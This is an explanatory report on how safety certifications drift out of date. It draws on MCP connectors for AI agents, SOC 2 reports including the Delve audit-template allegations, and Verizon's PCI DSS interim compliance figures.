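# Why safety certifications for software components decay, and how AI agent ecosystems might avoid it

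## What a certificate covers and how software departs from it

A software certificate is a third party's statement that a product, a company or an AI agent met stated requirements when somebody examined it. Government departments ask for one before they buy a firewall, and companies ask for one before they give customer records to a supplier. Anyone who installs an app from a store also relies on one, usually without thinking about it. In this report, "certificate" includes audit reports, trust badges and store approvals, since they serve the same purpose.

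People want certificates because they cannot inspect the software themselves. An examiner inspects it once on their behalf, but developers keep changing it afterward.

Suppose a small company writes a calendar tool that lets an AI assistant look up its user's appointments. In January a reviewer examines the tool and certifies that it can read appointments but cannot alter them, and that it passes the data to nobody else. The company ships an update every Monday, and by the end of June it has shipped about 25. The certificate still carries January's date. It may still be true, but nobody has checked, and it would read the same if an update had made it false.

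The example is invented but plausible. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a Google Calendar connector with five functions, all of them read-only.

### The life of a certificate

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets out the official vocabulary for certification. It starts with the requirement, a stated need or expectation that can be detailed or general. A tester can check whether the calendar tool contacts any server besides the calendar provider's. A general requirement such as "handles data responsibly" is much harder to check, and violations of it are much harder to catch.

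A certificate also has a scope, which is the parts of the system that the examiner looks at, and it covers only those parts. The January reviewer might examine the program that the assistant talks to but not the company's database behind it. That would be a legitimate choice, and few users would learn of it. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of failures under the Common Criteria scheme for certifying security products, points out that a product can hold a certificate even if its most-used features were outside the agreed scope and nobody examined them.

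The examination can be a test (running the tool and measuring what it does), an inspection (looking at it and judging) or an audit (collecting evidence on how far it meets the requirements). Somebody then reviews the results, decides whether the tool meets the requirements, and issues the statement. To count as certification under ISO/IEC's definition, the statement must come from an issuer that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. If the calendar company vouches for its own tool, its statement is only a "declaration". A certificate does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee.

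After a certificate is issued, the scheme may provide for surveillance, which means repeating the examination systematically so that the statement stays valid. For example, the reviewer might rerun the January tests every quarter. The certificate may also have an expiry date, such as the following January. Before that date, the issuer can suspend it temporarily or revoke it permanently, typically because the product no longer meets the requirements, but sometimes because the client asks. The issuer can revoke a certificate for a failed requirement only if it learns of the failure, and without surveillance it has to learn of it from a customer, a journalist or an attacker's victim.

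### Practices, versions and listings

A certificate can cover how a company works. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum, gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, a programme for certifying how organisations manage information security. An auditor of the calendar company would ask whether a second programmer checks each change and whether departing staff lose their passwords. Such a certificate goes out of date when the company becomes lax about these practices. Weekly updates don't affect it because it isn't tied to a version, but for the same reason it gives a buyer little information about what this Monday's version does.

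A certificate for a fixed product version, by contrast, gives precise information about that build but none about the next. Patel describes what it covers as a frozen pair, one version in one configuration, and reports that Common Criteria evaluations routinely take months to years. If a laboratory took six months to evaluate the calendar tool, the certificate would be about 26 versions out of date when issued. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), based on interviews about certification practice, already judged that practice incompatible with frequent releases.

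Another form of certification is a listing in a store or directory, where an operator approves a product and offers it to users. How long a listing stays reliable depends on what the operator freezes. OpenAI allows a developer one published version of each tool integration at a time, with at most one more in review. On the company's developer forum, jbrodriguez asked in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* why a small edit to an approved tool's description had not reached users. The answer was that the store keeps a snapshot of the reviewed description. This protects users against unannounced rewording, but the program on the developer's own server is not frozen and can change its behavior while the approved description stays the same.

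### Certified state, deployed state and drift

The certified state is the exact version, configuration and environment that the examiner evaluated. The deployed state is what users are running now, including their settings, the outside code the software depends on, and any remote services it calls. Drift is any difference that develops between the two.

Either the vendor or the user can cause a system to drift from what was certified. The calendar company may ship a new version, or a user who never updates anything may switch on an option that the reviewer had left off. Patel describes these as two clocks running against the certificate, the product's and the deployment's, and adds that there is no signal when a system leaves its certified state.

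Drift can be harmless or even improve the software, but it removes the evidence for the certified claims. A security patch takes software out of its certified state and makes it safer, and most of the calendar tool's 25 updates probably fixed a bug or moved a button. The claims from January may still hold in June, but the January examination no longer shows that they do. Finding out requires re-verification, which means checking again, after a change or an interval, whether the certified claims still hold.

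### Agents and tools that run elsewhere

An agent is an AI model connected to tools and instructions so that it can carry out tasks by acting on other systems. Many agents connect to their tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. The agent learns what a tool does from the tool definition, which consists of a name, a description and an input format. Under the current standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a model can discover and call tools automatically, so anyone who edits a tool's description can change when an agent uses the tool without changing the tool's code.

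According to Google Cloud's *MCP server overview*, local MCP servers typically run on the user's machine and remote ones on the service's own infrastructure. The user never installs a remote calendar tool. Instead, the agent's software gets the list of tools from the company's server, gives it to the model, and sends each request back over the network. If the company changes the program on Monday, every user has the changed tool that day, without a download and with no old copy on disk to compare it with. The MCP standard permits the list of tools to change over time and recommends, but does not require, that servers notify subscribed clients when it does. If a tool's behavior changes but its definition does not, the list stays the same, so the recommendation does not apply. OpenAI warns developers that it has not verified remote MCP servers.

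### Four ways of coming apart

Most obviously, the component changes. In March the calendar company adds a function that creates meetings, so the January finding that the tool cannot alter anything is now wrong. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors, the add-ons through which those two assistants reach other services, from mid-May to the end of June 2026. It counted 21 that went from read-only to being able to create, edit or delete content. PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, and its figure does not distinguish additions that passed a new review from those that nobody checked.

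A component's surroundings can also change while the component stays the same. The calendar tool may rely on a library that another team maintains or a search service that another company runs, and either can change. An administrator may give the tool a password that grants more access. The tool's owner may sell it, which leaves the code unchanged but gives the buyer control of future updates.

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks. Every recorded version number stayed the same, yet 7 tools came to answer differently. Three of them report the weather, so their answers ought to change. Another three changed only the text of their error messages, after the team reinstalled the same versions of their servers, which accept a range of releases of a shared library. The seventh recommends pages from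 Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers moved steadily away from the originals and reached the top of the team's scale of difference on day 55, judging by the logs because of the remote service behind it. The team did not count an eighth tool, which, after a rename on the machine that hosted it, began listing a second folder among those it was allowed to open. The results show that a tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same, but 7 in 59 is not an estimate for the whole market, because the tools were reputable, read-only and not randomly sampled.

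For a whole agent, the surroundings include its tools. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) uses the term "authority drift" for a change in what an agent is able or permitted to do. A new tool with write access, broader credentials or an edited tool definition can cause it, even when the model, the application code and the list of software dependencies look unchanged.

Sometimes the software stays the same and only what people know about it changes. In May, for example, a researcher discovers that the encryption used by the unchanged calendar tool is breakable. This happened with ROCA, a weakness in cryptographic keys. Patel cites it because researchers found it in chips certified at high assurance levels.

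A certificate can also be false when issued. The calendar tool might already have been copying appointments to an advertising firm in January, unnoticed because the reviewer never watched its network traffic. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of Common Criteria certificates, describes a product that was certified with three already public flaws, which its maker did not fix until three years after certification.

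A certificate decays when it stops being true or relevant because the component, its surroundings or what is known about it has changed. A certificate that was already false when it was issued has not decayed.

If a certificate promises resistance to skilled attackers, then the certificates for chips with the ROCA weakness were also false from the start, because the chips were always weak. But it is more useful to ask what an examiner could have known on the day of issue. Nobody had published ROCA when the examiners did their work, so only a later check could have caught it, whereas the three flaws in *sec-certs* were already there for anyone to read. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. More frequent checks will catch a calendar tool that starts altering appointments in March, but a reviewer who never watches network traffic will issue the same false certificate however often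 the check is repeated.

### What to ask of a scheme

The same five questions apply to an auditor's report on a company, a laboratory certificate and a store's badge.

1. What did the examiner examine? The name on a certificate is often larger than its scope. "Calendar tool, approved" might mean that somebody ran the program, or only that somebody read its description.

2. What could change without anyone examining it? For the calendar tool the candidates include its code, its settings, its libraries, the remote service and the owner. A scheme may watch one of these closely and ignore the rest.

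3. What triggers a new check? It may be a date, a new version, an incident or a complaint. The EU's AI Act uses "substantial modification", which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The same work argues that nobody can measure this for an agent until somebody has defined which parts of its running state, such as its tools and its memory, belong to the assessed system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots, proposes a graded rule: analyse the impact of every safety-relevant change, rerun selected tests for small ones, and reserve a renewed evaluation for changes to core behaviour or exposure to hazards. It counts new users and newly discovered hazards as changes, along with software updates, since a claim about a deployed system "can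 lapse without an obvious failure".

4. How long does a mismatch last? The period runs from the change until somebody repairs the software, revokes the certificate or re-verifies the new state. Most of it may pass before anyone notices. If the calendar tool starts altering appointments in early February and the next examination falls the following January, users could rely on a false certificate for eleven months.

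5. Who pays? Under Common Criteria the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which, as Patel notes, economists have long criticised as a conflict of interest. A laboratory that finds fewer problems is a more attractive supplier. Weekly updates add a plainer difficulty: somebody has to pay for every repeat check, while the harm from a skipped one falls mostly on users, who had no part in choosing the examiner.

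## SOC 2 reports on a company's controls

A bank that wants to buy the calendar tool will probably ask for a SOC 2 report before it asks to see any code. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and a SOC 2 report is an accountant's written opinion on the controls, or safeguards, that a company has set up to look after its customers' data. For example, a second programmer approves each change, a manager closes the accounts of departing staff, and somebody tests the backups. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these examinations.

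SOC reports date from 2011, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 feature in the Journal of Accountancy. A SOC 2 examination can address security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add any of the others.

A SOC 2 report is technically an attestation, not a certification. Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* explains that management makes claims about its controls and a CPA gives an opinion on those claims, covering only the controls in scope and the stated period. The CPA can conclude that the controls meet the criteria, that they do so apart from stated failings, that they do not, or that there was too little evidence to decide. Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* points out that there is no badge or public registry. Salespeople and buyers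 mostly ignore the difference between an attestation and a certification. They talk about "SOC 2 compliance", a term that examiners never use, and treat a recent report as a pass.

### What the auditor examines

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a past period, usually three to twelve months. For the calendar company, a Type I auditor would read the rule that a second programmer approves every change and judge whether it makes sense. A Type II auditor would also look for evidence that programmers followed the rule from January to June.

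The company makes several choices before the auditor starts. It picks and pays the auditor, and economists have tested in experiments how this arrangement affects auditors' honesty. It also sets the boundary of the system to be audited, so the calendar company could include its main product and leave out a newer one. And it designs its own controls. The AICPA's criteria come with "points of focus", which suggest what a control might address, but Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a company need not have a control for each of them. The company and the auditor judge together whether the controls meet the criteria overall. Two companies can therefore have equally clean reports but quite different safeguards.

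When something happens often, the auditor checks only a sample. Suppose the calendar company's programmers made 400 changes to the code in six months and the auditor picks 25 at random to see whether a colleague approved them. If 8 of the 400 went through without approval, the chance that none of the 8 turns up in the sample is about 59%. If 40 did, the chance falls to about 7%. So sampling is likely to reveal that people routinely ignore a rule, but it can easily miss that they break it one time in fifty. The company usually supplies the list of changes, and a programmer who bypassed the normal system may have left no entry on it, so a careful auditor checks that the list is complete before sampling from it.

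Auditors cannot test some controls because nothing triggered them during the period under review. If a company had no security incident between January and June, the auditor cannot test how well its staff respond to one, and records that no incident occurred. Auditors can also simply ask the client whether a control works. Journal of Accountancy warns that a rushed examination may rely too much on such questions when the standards call for more thorough procedures.

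### From the observation period to the buyer's decision

Suppose the calendar company hires an auditor for a Type II examination covering the first half of 2025. The company still ships an update every Monday.

| Date | What happens | Days since the observation period ended | Updates since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | The observation period, which began on January 1, ends | 0 | 0 |
| September 15, 2025 | The auditor issues the report | 77 | 11 |
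| November 14, 2025 | The bank asks for the report, and the company adds a bridge letter | 137 | 19 |
| December 1, 2025 | The bank starts using the tool | 154 | 22 |
| September 15, 2026 | The auditor issues the next report | 442 | 63 |

The bridge letter is meant to cover the gap since June 30. In it, the company's management states that, as far as it knows, the controls have not changed in any important way since then. No auditor checks this statement, which ISO/IEC's vocabulary calls a declaration. A busy buyer may still give it the same weight as the auditor's opinion, which arrives in the same email. A manager can also sign the letter in good faith and be wrong, for example because nobody told them that the backups stopped running in August.

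Suppose the next report covers the twelve months to June 30, 2026. If the programmers stopped reviewing each other's changes in August 2025, the bank would first read about it in September 2026, about thirteen months later, and only if the auditor's sample included an unreviewed change.

A Type II report describes a past period, so a statement like "These controls worked from January to June 2025" stays true whatever happens in July. But the report becomes less relevant with time, because the bank cares about December and has to infer December's controls from June's. Sometimes that inference is sound. If programmers really do review every change, the habit protects users from bad updates that no auditor has looked at, including all 63 in the table, which is an advantage of certifying practices instead of versions. The inference fails when the practices change, for instance because the company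 lays off the second programmer, moves to another cloud provider or buys a competitor with looser habits.

### What lies outside the boundary

The auditor cannot have examined changes made after June 30. The audit also did not cover products outside the system boundary or much of what the company's suppliers did, even during the observation period.

The calendar tool might run on rented cloud servers and send the text of appointments to another company's AI model. For each supplier, the calendar company can include the supplier's controls in its own examination or "carve out" the supplier. With a carve-out, the report describes what the supplier does and lists the safeguards the calendar company assumes the supplier has, but the auditor does not test them. The auditor may check that the calendar company monitors the supplier, perhaps by reading the supplier's own SOC 2 report. But that report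 has its own boundary and period. If it covers the year to September 2024, the two reports do not overlap, and neither contains any evidence about the supplier in the first half of 2025.

The buyer has responsibilities too. The calendar company's report may be based on the assumption that the bank closes former employees' accounts. If the bank forgets, the tool is less safe than the report indicates, through no fault of the vendor. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* advises buyers to review these user responsibilities along with the bridge letter, the carved-out suppliers and any new products or data flows that fall outside the audit window. Bright Defense sells compliance services, but its advice follows from how the reports work. The bank therefore still has to do a fair amount of the checking it hoped the report would replace.

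### How often controls lapse after a clean report

The timeline shows that a lapse can stay hidden for a year, but not how often lapses happen. To measure that, a researcher would want a few hundred companies with clean reports, a retest of the same controls three or six months later, and a record of the security incidents that followed. Even assembling the sample is hard, because companies may give SOC 2 reports only to specified parties who know the system well enough to understand them, and there is no register to draw from. The next year's report includes any failures the auditor found, so it would partly answer the question, but it goes to the same restricted readers. Better data exist for the payment-card industry, where assessors have published measured lapse rates between annual assessments.

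Some published SOC 2 figures measure the quality of auditors, not whether companies maintain their controls after an audit. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits and looked up how each had fared when other accountants reviewed its work. Of these, 193 (74%) had received a clean pass and made it public. Among the other 68 were firms that had hidden their result, let their review go out of date or never had one. These findings can help a company choose an auditor, but they are not evidence about drift, since an excellent auditor's client can still stop testing its backups the week after the auditor leaves. A vendor's claim that some percentage of companies "fall out of compliance" within months deserves no weight unless the vendor also discloses how many companies it followed, which controls it retested and when.

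### The Delve allegations

The most prominent dispute over SOC 2 reports in 2026 is about whether auditors tested controls independently, rather than about drift. Delve, a startup founded in 2023 by MIT dropouts Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and similar examinations. It had been valued at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). On March 19, 2026, a former client using the pseudonym DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without independent testing, which Delve denies.

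The accusation depends on who is allowed to write each part of a report. DeepDelver explains that the company under examination describes its system, lists its controls and signs an assertion that the description is accurate. The independent auditor must write the tests, their results and the overall opinion. If the firm that sells the preparation software writes them instead, the controls have not been independently examined.

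DeepDelver's evidence is a spreadsheet that Delve had left publicly accessible, with links to hundreds of clients' reports. The collection held 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. One clumsy sentence about security software on staff computers appears in 493 of the 494. The figure of 493 is the number of reports that share this sentence, though other writers have since cited it as the number of near-identical reports. DeepDelver does argue that the reports differed only in a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and a staff chart.

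A shared sentence proves little, especially in the system description, which the client is allowed to write from a template. Kaushik replies in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that policy templates are standard on every compliance platform. The shared test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports contain the finding that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because "there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. All 259 also record no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities.

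If we generously assume that each client had only a 1% chance of a reportable incident during its observation period, which DeepDelver puts at three months, the chance that all 259 had none is about 7%. That is low but not absurd, and DeepDelver does not rule it out either. But if each client had even a 10% chance of a significant staff change in three months, the chance that none of the 259 had one is about one in 700 billion. The real odds depend on the clients, most of whose staffing records are private, but startups tend to hire and lose people, so it is much more plausible that somebody copied the sentence.

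DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the client had filled in the description of its system. Kaushik had told clients that the leaked documents were drafts, so the final versions could have differed, but DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms approved the same template.

Delve replied publicly on April 3 with both a denial and an apology. Kaushik wrote that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, taken internal data and used it for a smear campaign of "fabricated claims" and "cherry-picked screenshots". According to Infinity Compliance, the company also said that it had never signed an audit report, since that is the auditors' job. Kaushik conceded that Delve had fallen short of its own standard while growing quickly. He said it was removing some audit firms from its network, halting any automation that touched the auditors' work,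 and offering active customers a free second audit. None of this settles whether the original reports were sound. An innocent company might offer new audits to calm its customers, and how the documents leaked doesn't affect whether they are genuine.

Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said the accelerator had asked Delve to leave over a breakdown of trust, according to Hills in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. Kocalar described the split as "parting ways".

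For *Doomsday for Delve*, a Gazetteer SF reporter contacted the 11 clients that DeepDelver had named. Only a handful answered, and none defended the company. Clients had good reason not to defend it whether or not the claims were true, so this is weak evidence for the claims. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still described them as allegations.

### Why a buyer cannot tell a false report from a stale one

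If the allegations are true, the claim that an independent accountant had tested the controls was already false when the audit firm signed it, so this would not be a case of decay.

Scape, a Delve customer, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), published the day after the accusation, that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve, and that the issue was whether Delve had properly verified them. If Scape is right, its report could be accurate about the controls and still be worthless as evidence of them. DeepDelver describes a worse case at the author's own employer, which knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because nobody had time to rewrite them, and published Delve's ready-made page of security claims before doing any of the work.

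In December, the bank might review two suppliers whose clean reports have much the same wording. The first had an honest examination but stopped testing its backups in August. The second never tested them, and its auditor signed a template. If the bank asks each supplier for a backup test from the past three months, neither can produce one. The bank learns that the control is missing today, but not when it went missing. To find that out, it would need records from January to June, which are held by the suppliers and auditors whose word is in doubt.

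DeepDelver could detect copying because a leak made it possible to compare hundreds of reports, whereas a buyer normally sees one report per supplier. By DeepDelver's account, quite a few large customers never opened the report, while stricter ones asked for the penetration test and risk assessment behind it. Those requests exposed the gaps, and DeepDelver's employer lost several deals as a result. Buyers have an incentive to ask for this evidence. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for a flawed report may fall on the companies that relied on it.

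### The accounting profession's response in 2026

Accountants were worried about quick reports before Delve became known outside the industry. Journal of Accountancy's feature, published about six weeks before DeepDelver's post, describes dozens of software vendors that promise "compliance" in weeks or even hours. They refer their customers to networks of mostly small audit firms, some of which sign very large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from such a firm would be identical apart from the client's logo. The critics have a commercial interest, as they work for firms that charge more and take longer. They concede that the software is useful for collecting evidence directly from a client's systems, which is better than emailing dozens of screenshots. The vendors argue that it makes SOC 2 cheaper and easier to obtain.

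In April the AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) warned that business ties between auditors and software vendors can pose significant threats to compliance with the profession's code of conduct. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) summarises the message: the auditor's scope, timing, evidence and conclusions must follow from professional standards, not from a commercial relationship or a promise of speed. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one vendor, and would lose them by failing a few, is in a difficult position even if the vendor never mentions results.

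The May guidance went to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other accounting firms' work. Its most useful point is that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a templated report can look respectable on its own. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers who see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, may pull several engagements, often about five, from different partners at the firm. They can then compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. If risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are the same for every client, the reviewer will probably judge the work "nonconforming", meaning it falls materially short of professional standards. The firm may then have to revise its quality management or let an outsider review its completed work. The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders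 of upcoming reviews directly, starting June 1.

This is much the same comparison that DeepDelver made, but the people now making it have the authority to act on it. The AICPA requires firms in the programme to undergo peer review only once every three years, so a firm that passed in April 2026 might not face the new comparison until 2029. The comparison also addresses only bad examinations. If a peer reviewer confirms that an auditor did honest work on January to June, that doesn't show what the client did in August.

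The AICPA is also rewriting the criteria for judging controls. Its SOC 2 Working Group is taking comments on a draft until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). In November it published a companion draft on how a company should describe its system. The boundary and the carved-out suppliers appear in that description. KPMG expects the new criteria to be shorter and to cover AI. The AICPA also announced a separate partnership in October on certifying AI agents.

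Changes to the attestation standards, which govern how the accountant conducts the examination, are further off. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board issued its main draft on February 26, 2026, and comments closed on June 30. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) reports that the draft would strengthen the provisions on evidence and risk assessment, and that the board had issued no final standard by August 22. If the board approves it, the standard would apply to engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029, according to RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*. Auditors could adopt it earlier, but those who want to finish examinations quickly would have little reason to.

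## Payment card security between annual assessments

Companies that handle payment cards must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a long list of safeguards for card data. Visa released the first version in December 2004, and the PCI Security Standards Council, formed in 2006, now maintains it. The Council's chief technology officer, Troy Leach, told Goodspeed (2018) in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* that the Council writes the rules but does not enforce them. Large merchants must satisfy an assessor every year.

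Verizon, the American telecoms company, runs one of the larger assessment businesses and has published its assessors' findings since 2010. The findings include what assessors saw before companies fixed problems to pass their annual assessment.

### What an interim assessment measures

Version 3.2.1 of the standard, in force from January 2019 to March 2024, had 12 key requirements, which broke down into 79 controls and 252 more detailed requirements. Requirement 11, for example, called for regular security testing. One of its controls was to scan the network for known weaknesses, and an assessor checked this partly by asking for four passing scans from the previous twelve months.

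Companies undergo an interim assessment before the annual validation, according to Verizon's *2016 Payment Security Report*. The assessor lists every missing safeguard, and the company fixes them, which took about 90 days on average. The final validation usually comes after these fixes, so it describes the company's security only after repairs. A retailer could stop installing security patches every spring, catch up every autumn, and still show its bank a pass every year. Breat called this pattern the "Peak & Valley" curve in *Beyond PCI*, a presentation for Verizon's consulting business.

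Verizon counts a company as fully compliant at the interim stage only if every applicable control is in place, which is a very strict test when there are so many to check. If a company had a 99% chance of having each of the 252 detailed requirements in place on a given day, and lapses were independent, it would pass only about 8% of the time. Real pass rates should be somewhat higher because lapses tend to cluster. For example, one departing administrator may have handled several of the requirements.

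### Twelve years of results

The newest figures, from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), are for 2023. The rest of the table is history.

| Year of the data | Passed every control | Failed at least one | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% | 92.5% | 47.1% |
| 2013 | 11.1% | 88.9% | 14.4% |
| 2014 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 6.4% |
| 2015 | 48.4% | 51.6% | 6.8% |
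| 2016 | 55.4% | 44.6% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 72.1% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 56.6% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 61.1% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 67.6% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 85.7% | 4.5% |

The pass rate fell sharply after 2016, but the average share of controls that companies were missing (last column) also fell, from 5.8% in 2016 to 4.5% in 2023. These averages imply that the companies that failed were missing, on average, about 13% of their controls in 2016 and about 5% in 2023. Verizon suspects that preparing for the next version of the standard, which replaced 3.2.1 in March 2024, took up time that staff would otherwise have spent on upkeep.

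The 2023 pass rate also comes from a small group. Verizon reports checking 29,120 requirements, but the pass rates for all twelve key requirements that year correspond to whole numbers of companies out of 63. The 2022 rates fit 34 companies in the same way. If these inferred totals are right, 9 of 63 companies passed in 2023 (14.3%) and 11 of 34 passed in 2022 (32.4%). Even if these were random samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 25% in 2023 and from 19% to 49% in 2022, so some of the fall may be chance. By comparison, American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount* (2020) put the number of validation reports behind Verizon's 2020 edition at 334. Verizon considers the 2021 figures unreliable because the pandemic reduced the number of assessments.

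### Whether the measure stayed the same

Verizon's "interim" figures probably didn't measure compliance between annual assessments, at least in the early years. Its first reports used the word "initial" where later ones have "interim". Network Computing's *Most Organizations Fall Short On PCI DSS, Verizon Reports* (2011) said about one in five companies were fully compliant in their "Initial Report on Compliance". In 2014, Verizon's Rodolphe Simonetti described the newly released 11.1% figure as compliance "during the first assessment", according to InternetNews' *Initial PCI Compliance Only 11 Percent*. A year later, Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* (2015) listed the same 11.1% under "interim assessment".

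These could be two names for the same thing, the assessor's first check in each annual cycle. But a company that has never passed can also fail that check, and it has no certificate to decay. For the recent data, Verizon states that nearly all the companies had passed before. For 2014, the table's 20.0% covers all companies. A better number is 28.6%, the share of companies still fully compliant less than a year after a successful validation. It may be higher because the larger group included newcomers.

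The series has other breaks. The average share of missing controls fell from 47.1% to 14.4% between 2012 and 2013. A change in Verizon's clients or in its counting seems more likely than such a large improvement in one year. Verizon also later changed its published pass rates for 2015, from 37.1% to 48.4%, and for 2017, from 52.5% to 52.2%. By 2020 it was pooling its data with five outside contributors, according to Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020).

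The changes from year to year are therefore weak evidence about whether the industry got better or worse. The finding that failure was common is more robust. More than half of the companies failed in ten of the twelve years, and 44.6% failed in the best year.

### Which safeguards lapse

Requirement 11, regular testing, had the lowest pass rate of the twelve in every year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, 47.6% of companies had all of it in place. The next lowest were secure software and patching (52.4%), user identification (57.1%) and secure configuration (58.7%). Encrypting card data in transit had the highest rate, at 90.5%.

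In 2023, companies did better on the detailed controls for setting up security measures than on those for maintaining them. Of these companies, 96.9% had documented their procedures for monitoring and testing, but only 61.5% fully met the control for running vulnerability scans. For antivirus software, 93.8% had installed it properly and 84.6% had maintained it. The inventory of systems that the standard covers goes out of date whenever somebody adds a server, and only 72.3% of companies had a satisfactory one.

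Unlike an installed firewall, which keeps running unattended, a quarterly scan happens only if someone remembers it. A company with a 95% chance of completing each scan has only an 81% chance of completing four in a row, and it can't make up a missed scan later. Each new critical patch likewise starts another one-month deadline. Digital Transactions' *Nearly Two-Thirds of Organizations Fall Out of PCI Compliance a Year Later* (2015) lists some ordinary reasons for failure: the person responsible leaves, the company scans for external threats but not internal ones, or it changes scanning vendors and loses the old results, so it may have done the scans but be unable to prove it.

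Recurrence can't be the whole explanation, because 96.9% of companies kept up their checks for unauthorised wireless access points, which also have to be repeated. Leach gave American Banker a different explanation, that attackers improve and a company whose security stays the same falls behind. That is a good reason to worry about static security, but it explains little of Verizon's series, because assessors compare companies with the standard and not with the attackers. A company that changes nothing fails the assessment only where the standard requires continual updates, as it does with patches.

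### How far the figures can be generalised

Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reports that most of Verizon's clients were Fortune 500 companies or other large merchants, which have traditionally complied best. Large merchants have more staff for the work than small ones, but also far more systems to track. Verizon sells help with compliance, so poor results help its business, but it does not claim that its sample is representative and admits that it does not know what share of the world's assessments it covers.

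A control can also fail an assessment for reasons other than a lapse. It may have been missing the year before and the previous assessor didn't notice, in which case the certificate was false from the start. Or the company may have opened a new data centre, or the Council may have added a requirement. The pass rate doesn't distinguish these cases from lapses. Failures in repeated tasks such as scans and patches are the most convincing evidence of decay, because a company that passed a year earlier must have shown an assessor that it was doing them.

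How soon companies fall out of compliance is also uncertain. Verizon's 2016 report put it at three to nine months after the last validation for most organisations. Richard Moulds of Thales e-Security, which also sells security products, said in American Banker's *More Merchants Reach PCI Compliance, But Not All Stay There* (2015) that it happens "almost instantly". Like the bank reading its suppliers' SOC 2 reports, an interim assessor may be unable to tell how long a control has been missing. The 90 days of repair add to that time, and throughout them the company's bank still has last year's clean result on file.

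### Were breached companies compliant?

A company can lack a required control without being breached. Verizon regards individual control failures as largely inevitable, and wants companies to fix them quickly and have other layers of protection in place meanwhile. But Verizon reported in 2015 that in ten years of investigations, its forensic team had found "not a single company" to be compliant at the time of the breach. It took this as a sign of how important the standard is.

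The obvious reply is that an investigator who arrives after a breach will nearly always find some lapse, because they can work backwards from where the attacker got in, and a single missing control makes a company non-compliant. Most companies also fail this test without a breach. If breached companies had been no worse than Verizon's other clients in 2014, of whom 80% failed, there would still be an 11% chance that ten breached companies in a row were all non-compliant. For fifty in a row the chance is about one in 70,000, so the high failure rate alone can't explain a run that long, but closer examination after a breach could.

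Some defenders of the standard go further and argue that a company that suffers a breach cannot have been compliant. Vijayan (2015), who relays the argument, concedes that it sounds circular but thinks Verizon's findings lend it some support. Taken literally, it means that no breach could count as evidence against the standard, and that a customer would find out whether a certificate was reliable only after losing the data. It is also hard to reconcile with Verizon's own 2016 report, which gives the example of antivirus software that satisfies the standard and still misses a lot of malware. A company could therefore have every control in place and still be breached through one that doesn't work very well.

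Verizon's more detailed findings are better evidence. Every breached company lacked several key requirements, including controls that were material to the breach. According to eWEEK, only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card breach had Requirement 10, which covers logging and monitoring, in place at the time. At interim assessments, the figure was 70.6% in 2022 and 60.3% in 2023. The strictness of the overall test can't explain the gap, because all three figures cover the same single requirement.

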